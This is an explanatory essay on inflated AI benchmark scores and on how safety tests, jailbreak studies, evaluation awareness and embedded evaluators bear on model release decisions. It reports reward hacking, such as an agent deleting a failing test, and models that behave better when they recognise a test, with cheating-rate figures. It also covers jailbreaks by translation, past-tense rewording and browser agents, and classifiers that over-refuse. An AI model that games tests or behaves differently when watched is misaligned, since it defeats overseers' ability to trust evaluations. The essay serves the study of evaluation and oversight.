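A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a program that scores the answers. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of school arithmetic problems, each with a single number as its answer. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent gets 500 fault reports from real software projects and has to repair the code. A repair counts only if it passes tests that the agent can't see. Both benchmarks are catalogues of concrete scenarios, with every value fixed in advance and the answers on the internet. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI companies use such scores to promote new models and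 that their customers use them to decide what to buy.

A score is inflated if the model could not match it on fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty. This can happen whether or not the model has the ability being tested. Suppose two students take an exam, and both remember every answer they have seen in advance. One can solve 90 per cent of problems of that kind and has seen a tenth of the exam, while the other can solve 20 per cent and has seen nine-tenths of it. They score 91 and 92 per cent, so the first score is inflated by one point and the second by 72.

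### Four routes to a higher score

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, is often accidental. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its problems. Benchmark-like questions also turn up in the smaller datasets used to teach a model to follow instructions, and some developers add test items on purpose. Many developers filter out text that shares long strings of words with a known test, but a paraphrase or translation can get through.

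Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the test. If the benchmark contains arithmetic word problems, they can write or generate 100,000 more in the same style. This may be legitimate engineering or tuning to the benchmark, depending on how far the improvement carries over to other tasks.

A third way to overfit to a benchmark is to build many variants of a model and publish the one that scores best. This inflates results, as it does for driving software.

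The last is to exploit the scoring program. *ImpossibleBench* gives the example of an agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the fault. Even without such tricks, a program may accept work that people would reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review AI-written repairs for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and found that the maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests. METR adds that benchmarks are still informative. METR's result concerns what the tests measure, so a model could have this problem without overfitting.

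### Fresh tests of the same difficulty

The most direct way to measure inflation is to write a second test as similar as possible to the first. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote new problems without AI, other people solved them independently, and the researchers discarded every problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed all the checks. The resulting test, GSM1k, was hard to tell from the original. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new test was no harder.

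The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Models more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorised test items, although this likelihood explained only about a third of the variation. The best models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap. Overfitted models could still do arithmetic, and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, solved over half of the new problems despite a 6-point drop.

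These results are for models from 2024. The strong models may have avoided contamination, or their training data may have included the test and they could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because only the largest of Mistral's models had no gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

A comparison from November 2026 found larger gaps in a harder field. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and slightly changes the requirements or the starting code, such as by requiring lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rerun with two Chinese models.

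| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Both models lost a little under a fifth of their successes, slightly less than the average loss of the driving systems in CARLA's altered scenarios. Lowercase file names hardly make a task harder, but some of the other changes may have added difficulty, and nobody has measured how people cope with them.

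A model with an inflated score may still have improved substantially, as the same benchmark shows. An earlier model in the Kimi series, K2.6, scored 24 per cent on DeepSWE in May 2026, according to VentureBeat. By November, K3.1 Pro had reached 84 per cent on the original tasks and 68 per cent on the altered ones. If K2.6 would also have scored 24 per cent on the altered tasks, about 44 of the 60 points gained carried over to them. This estimate is rough because the two measurements used different test set-ups, but a rise from 24 to 68 per cent in six months is far too large to be explained by familiarity with the test.

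### Test answers in the training data

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems that distort the score in opposite directions.

One reason is that many tests reject correct work. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59 per cent). In one task, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the instructions, so an agent that repairs the fault but names its function differently fails. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, no model without that knowledge could score above 83.6 per cent on the benchmark's 500 tasks. The best published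 score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

The other reason is that the models' training data included information about some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the instructions did not require and roughly which software version introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's text and official fix from little more than the task's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a fragment of the bug report.

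OpenAI competes with the makers of the other two models, but its evidence is just as damaging to its own model. It published examples rather than a rate, so the audit proves contamination without measuring how much it raised the scores. The 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. Solving them from memory would inflate an agent's score, but the agent could still be better at repairing software than its score suggests, because the flawed tests reject some of its correct repairs.

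*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* attempts to measure the size of the effect in four Chinese base models. A base model has been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote the next questions in the test, in order, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a misspelling ("examble") from a programming task. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the entire question and the reference answer without having either in its input.

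The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This correction is severe, because a model gets no credit for a leaked question that it could have answered anyway. Dividing ERNIE's corrected score by the share of items that did not leak gives its accuracy on those items:

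| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 96.3% | 100 | 3.7 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86% |

On GSM8K, ERNIE answered 92 per cent of the leaked items correctly and 86 per cent of the others. This gap is about the same as Phi-2's and much smaller than the fall from 91 to 17 suggests. The last column probably overstates the model's ability, since it may have trained on items that it didn't recite. The HumanEval figure in that column is also based on only six problems. Still, the corrected score is a poor estimate of ability, and ERNIE's fall to last place doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models.

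Finished models also show signs of leaks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state hidden rules that it had not been given, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, K3. In a task to write a harmony in the style of Bach, it listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. However, a model that knows music theory might guess conventional ranges, and an automatic judge counted the cases. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence. When they edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, K3.1 still followed the hidden rule.

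All these leaked items were found in Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can't run the same check on the base versions of GPT-6 or Claude, so the lack of results for those models is not evidence that they are free of leaked items.

### Picking the best variant for a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions for a model to memorise. Users type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score, much like a chess rating. Developers can still choose which variant of a model to publish.

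Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten. To see how much picking the best score could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The lead institution, Cohere, develops models that compete on the leaderboard.

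LMArena, which ran the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that any developer could test several variants, and that chance could explain the difference between the two identical copies' scores. That is true, but a developer who is allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from chance variation.

The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants to differ. Its own estimate, which covers only the effect of luck, is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. On a chess-style scale, a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6 per cent of votes,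 and a lead of 100 means 64 per cent. If the variants really differ, the best one is a better model by the voters' standard, and LMArena thinks helping developers find it is good.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, made a different objection to LMArena's first public reply. He argued that even if the published score is accurate, nobody learns about the dozens of variants that did worse, and their results would be some evidence of how reliably the company builds good models.

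Developers can also train on the questions Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result doesn't carry over to live voting, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Still, the limited benefit on other tasks is consistent with tuning to the benchmark.

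Arena has changed its rules only partly. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants in private and withdraw them. A score from private testing now counts as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release. This addresses lucky scores, but the results of withdrawn variants can still go unpublished. Arena also removes a model if the released version differs from the one it tested.

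### Evidence that rankings survive

Researchers worried about overfitting to reused test sets long before language models. In 2019, in work that inspired GSM1k, Recht and colleagues built new versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 image-recognition tests. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking largely held. A study of Kaggle competitions likewise found little overfitting from repeated submissions, which agrees with Blum and Hardt's result for the photo competition.

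This is good evidence that years of comparing scores on one test cause less overfitting than the theoretical worst case. If the models keep their ranking and all lose a similar amount, the new images may also have been harder. But those image classifiers learned from a separate training set, and Kaggle hides the answers from its entrants, so developers could adapt to the tests mainly through the scores. A language model may have been trained on the questions and answers themselves, and neither study tested for that.

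*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, with scores from a coding benchmark that its makers updated in October 2026. Cognition, which published it, sells an AI programming agent.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
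| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The order is the same in both versions except for SWE-2, which drops from third to last. The gaps between models changed much more. Claude Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7 points on the old version and by 17 on the new one. Cognition deliberately made the new tasks harder, with solutions that change 89 per cent more lines of code on average, so the drops in score alone don't show overfitting. The lower four may have been tuned to the old version, or may just be worse at long tasks. A buyer could have identified the best model from either version, but at least one version would have misled them about the size of its lead.

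Moritz Hardt, who co-authored the Ladder method for leaderboards, believes that benchmarks in general are fundamentally broken but can be repaired, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

### How private, new and generated tests have held up

Keeping the questions private is the simplest defence. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but publishes only sample questions that are not in the test. The questions are not fully private when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send them there. Zhang and colleagues trusted developers not to train on GSM1k, but held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so it could serve as a held-out test only until its release.

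Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether private benchmarks stay useful for longer. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models, and measure this with

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the difference between the best and the fifth-best score, divided by its standard error. By this measure, 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and private ones did no better than public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, however, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage.

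The researchers also calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, an unusual choice meant to stop huge benchmarks from dominating the index. If the best model scores 92 per cent on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 90 per cent, S is 0.93, which they class as very high. If the calculation used all 1,000 questions, S would be 0.09, which is low. A saturated benchmark does not necessarily have inflated scores, because the best models may all have mastered the task, which can happen even when a private test prevents contamination.

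Evaluators can instead use tasks written after the model's training data were collected. These can't be in the data, provided the developer gives the right cut-off date, but the advantage lasts only until the next model is trained. DeepSWE's tasks were new in May 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39 per cent on the older SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. DeepSWE's tasks are harder, so the difference does not measure how inflated the SWE-Bench Pro score was. By November, MaxxBench results suggested that at least two newer models were better at DeepSWE's own tasks than at close variations of them.

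The third approach is to generate new problems by computer. The simplest method is to change the numbers in an existing problem for each test run. Zhang and colleagues recognise that these variations cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. Drawing random speeds for a cut-in has the same limit. AI models can generate more varied problems. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked such problems for contamination by asking Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to reconstruct parts of a question that could not be worked out from the rest. The models succeeded much less often than on older benchmarks. This shows that the problems were new to them, but developers can use the same generation method to produce practice material.

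Because none of these defences lasts, Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail containing the results of leak checks, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on the tasks that appear clean. For ERNIE on GSM8K, the two scores would be 91 and about 86. Readers could then see that the first score is somewhat inflated but that the model can do most of the arithmetic.

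## Safety test catalogues for AI models

Companies rely partly on safety tests when they decide whether to release an AI model and how far to restrict it. An inflated safety score can therefore do more harm than an inflated coding score, which may lead a customer to choose the wrong model. Most safety tests start from a list of known harms.

### Three kinds of list

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, for testing general-purpose chatbots. Its prompts are meant to draw dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers out of the chatbot. They cover 12 hazard categories in three groups: physical hazards such as violent crime, non-physical ones such as defamation, and contextual ones such as medical advice, which may be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks. The categories are public, but MLCommons gives developers one set of prompts for practice and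 keeps another hidden for official results.

The hidden set is a held-out test, so it can reveal whether a model was tuned to particular prompts. But both sets cover the same 12 categories and test only text, so neither would detect an AI agent that deletes a customer's files.

AI companies also have their own safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities, set thresholds for them, and specify what the company must do when a model crosses one. OpenAI requires additional safeguards for a model with a "High" capability score, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, Anthropic concluded, for example, with some uncertainty, that the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed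 to develop a new one.

Companies usually publish the thresholds and a summary of the results, but they keep many of the questions about weapons secret, partly because a detailed test could help someone build a weapon. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a separate workstream to look for "unknown unknowns", or risks outside the list. Unlisted evidence can also change a company's judgement. According to its card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not because a model had crossed a threshold.

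Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models must assess four named systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, write scenarios for each risk they find, and include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Developers send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary.

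Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, so a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and under its timetable the Commission's power to impose fines began in August 2026. Models on the market before the duties applied have until August 2027 to comply. Neither the code nor the Act amounts to type approval, because no authority has to certify a model before its release.

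### How the comparison with vehicles works out

People who compare AI evaluation with other industries have mostly chosen finance and auditing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited supervisors who work inside banks. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, draws on independent auditing in several high-stakes industries. Vehicle approval is a closer match in one respect, because approval authorities, like AI evaluators, have to judge behaviour in situations that no list contains.

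| Part of vehicle approval | Counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|
| Bounded operational design domain | Weak: usage policies and restricted access |
| Parameters with units | None for prompts |
| Human driver as a benchmark | Partial: what a person could do without the model's help |
| Authority that picks tests before sale | None before release; the Commission can test models under the AI Act |
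| Audited safety processes | Partial: reports to the AI Office, and voluntary outside evaluators |
| Monitoring after sale | Incident reports and company records, but little for downloaded models |

The most important difference between automated vehicles and AI models is that the models have no defined design domain. A shuttle's manufacturer can confine it to a depot, whereas a chatbot's users may ask about anything from tax to explosives. Companies can restrict who uses a model more easily than what those people do with it. Anthropic, for example, offers the same model to the general public as Fable 5.1, with strict safeguards, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with fewer safeguards. A safety result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, much as a crash test applies to one version of a car. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks evaluators to disclose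 which system they tested, which tools it had, and how they tried to draw out its abilities.

Prompts also lack a measure like time to collision. A tester can vary the gap in a cut-in from 14 to 20 metres, but there is no agreed distance between two ways of asking for the same dangerous information. It's also hard to know how often each prompt occurs. Suppose a model answers 10,000 hidden prompts safely. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts from the same source. If users sent a million such requests a day, up to 300 could still get unsafe answers. Attackers would succeed more often because they can reword a request until it works, whereas other drivers rarely set out to make an automated vehicle fail.

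Regulators compare a vehicle's crashes with those of human drivers, but evaluators using a framework for weapons risks measure how much an AI model adds to what a person could already do. That amount depends on the person, since an answer that gives a beginner the missing step may add nothing for a trained chemist.

AI companies have an advantage in monitoring. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can look for misuse across all its users and withdraw a faulty version immediately. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights people have downloaded, so tests before release matter more for open-weight models.

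### When the wording, language or task changes

A model that refuses a harmful request in a test may comply with the same request in another form. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests in English. When the researchers translated each request into several languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, at least one translation worked for 79 per cent of the requests.

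Putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get a model to answer it. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned requests for instructions into questions about how people used to do the same thing, and GPT-4o's compliance rose from 1 to 88 per cent. Some of the increase came from repeated attempts, since the researchers tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each request. Adding past-tense examples to the training data could prevent the problem, but this doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds of rewording.

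A model's refusals in conversation were also a poor predictor of what it would do with a web browser. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) gave models control of a browser. When people reworded the requests, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and one based on o1-preview attempted 63.

These models are now old, and companies have added separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges even when the model itself would answer. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a serious way around its safeguards, for Fable 5.1. The classifiers also block some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin, much as an overcautious vehicle brakes for manhole covers. A list of only harmful requests would never detect these mistakes, since a model that refused everything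 would get a perfect score.

### Models that recognise a test

Rewording a test doesn't help much if the situation still looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding work. It asked 12 models several yes-or-no questions about each transcript, such as whether it seemed to have emerged naturally. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

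The researchers then measured how often a model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen test transcript than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would produce 0.5 and perfect sorting would produce 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

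Such figures depend a good deal on which transcripts are used. Every judge rated real transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those from other model families, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues also treat results from direct questions as an upper limit on how often models recognise tests unprompted. A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own, and even a model that can may never consider whether it is being tested during ordinary work.

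Some models consider whether they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming, and that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often.

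A lack of such remarks is only weak evidence that a model has not detected a test. Heidari and colleagues examined the internal activity of six open-weight models with a linear probe, a simple formula that looks for one pattern. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of the models' answers contained no sign that the model had detected a test. The probe may have partly detected the style of exam questions, but a model could also use that style to recognise a test.

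The comparison with Volkswagen is closest here, since its engine software also inferred a test from patterns that ordinary driving rarely matches. Engineers had to write that software, but a language model can develop the equivalent without anyone writing it. In the Olmo models, whose developers publish every stage of training, Heidari and colleagues found the distinction in the base version, before any training as an assistant. It became clearer after fine-tuning on example conversations.

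### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its guidelines. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its models don't always do so, but the size and direction of the effect are unclear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. By Anthropic's definition, a score of 6 means that the awareness shaped a concrete choice. However, cheema found little or no information on whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it would be in real use.

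In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a Claude model a task with a tempting shortcut and counted how often it cheated. In some runs, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
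| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model hardly reacted, while the newer one became much more honest. If a model like Fable 5.2 recognised 80 per cent of the tests in an evaluation, and cheated in 7 per cent of those and 34 per cent of the rest, it would cheat in 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34 = 12.4 per cent of all tests. The evaluator would then report about a third of the cheating rate to expect in real use, which is 34 per cent. The result concerns one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model also cheated on a separate coding task that had no such bait. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the line, so a model can behave better while also getting better at recognising tests.

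Testers can respond by making tests more like real use. OpenAI's researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. This is the nearest equivalent of a road emissions test. But Li and colleagues could still detect the original model's style in the scores even after replacing up to nine messages.

Researchers can also manipulate the model's internal signal that it is being tested and check whether its behaviour changes. Several teams have found that it does, according to Li and colleagues. Only the developer, or someone with deep access to its systems, can run this check on the strongest commercial models.

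### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm inside the company during development, and the risk depends partly on the company's own controls. Its main example is a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which it traces to a stage of development much too early for a final test to cover.

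METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* moved partly away from final tests by assessing how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. In another exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A catalogue of prompts tests a model's answers, so it would have missed these weaknesses in the company's controls.

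In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably, as described in Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

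| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | An agreed scope across training, tests and internal use | A few models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in fixed categories | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

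All three evaluators may explain publicly how the restrictions affected their work. This improves on the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), under which the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

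Apollo's assessment resembles the examination of a safety case, on which the new UN vehicle rules also rely. Apollo will test four claims: training did not reward models for subverting their developers, models do not attempt subversion in demanding tests, no model attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The claims support one another. For example, if monitors would miss that reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence, because any attempts would have gone unseen. A safety case has the same weakness if it is built only on tests that models can recognise as tests. Li and colleagues therefore recommend publishing evaluation-awareness scores alongside the results.

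Redactions limited how far outsiders could check the first major report from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK office, refused to supply the missing material because it was commercially sensitive and could help competitors move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

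METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. The objection about authority is strong, because a vehicle approval authority can refuse or withdraw a certificate, whereas these evaluators can only investigate, advise and publish. Gyges's case is weaker as an argument against giving these evaluators access, since they have already found vulnerabilities that outsiders could not have tested for.

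Incident reporting can reveal problems that neither a catalogue nor an evaluator has anticipated. Under the EU code, a company should file its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. As with vehicles, reporting depends on the company noticing the event.

### Catalogues as a minimum standard

Findings from embedded evaluators are difficult to compare between companies. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which most developers could not afford. A common catalogue costs far less, and a small company or a regulator with few specialists can run it on every model, including downloaded ones.

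A catalogue also catches familiar failures. If a new version of a chatbot starts giving instructions for self-harm, its developer should find out from a routine test, before anyone is harmed. The test still serves this purpose when developers expect it, because it uses requests that real people make.

The main objection is that developers tend to treat a minimum standard as the target. They may train a model to refuse the listed requests, advertise a high grade, and spend less on dangers the catalogue doesn't cover. Customers may then assume the grade applies to agent tasks that nobody tested. Attackers could also use a public list to work out which kinds of request a developer has probably neglected.

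Better test design can reduce these problems. An organiser could publish the categories and the criteria for an unsafe answer but keep the prompts secret. It could present each request as a direct question, a rewording, a translation and an agent task, and add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to penalise models that refuse too much. If a model failed 1 per cent of the direct questions but 20 per cent of the agent tasks, a customer would learn more from that difference than from an average of the two. The organiser would still have to replace the prompts regularly, as with any private benchmark.
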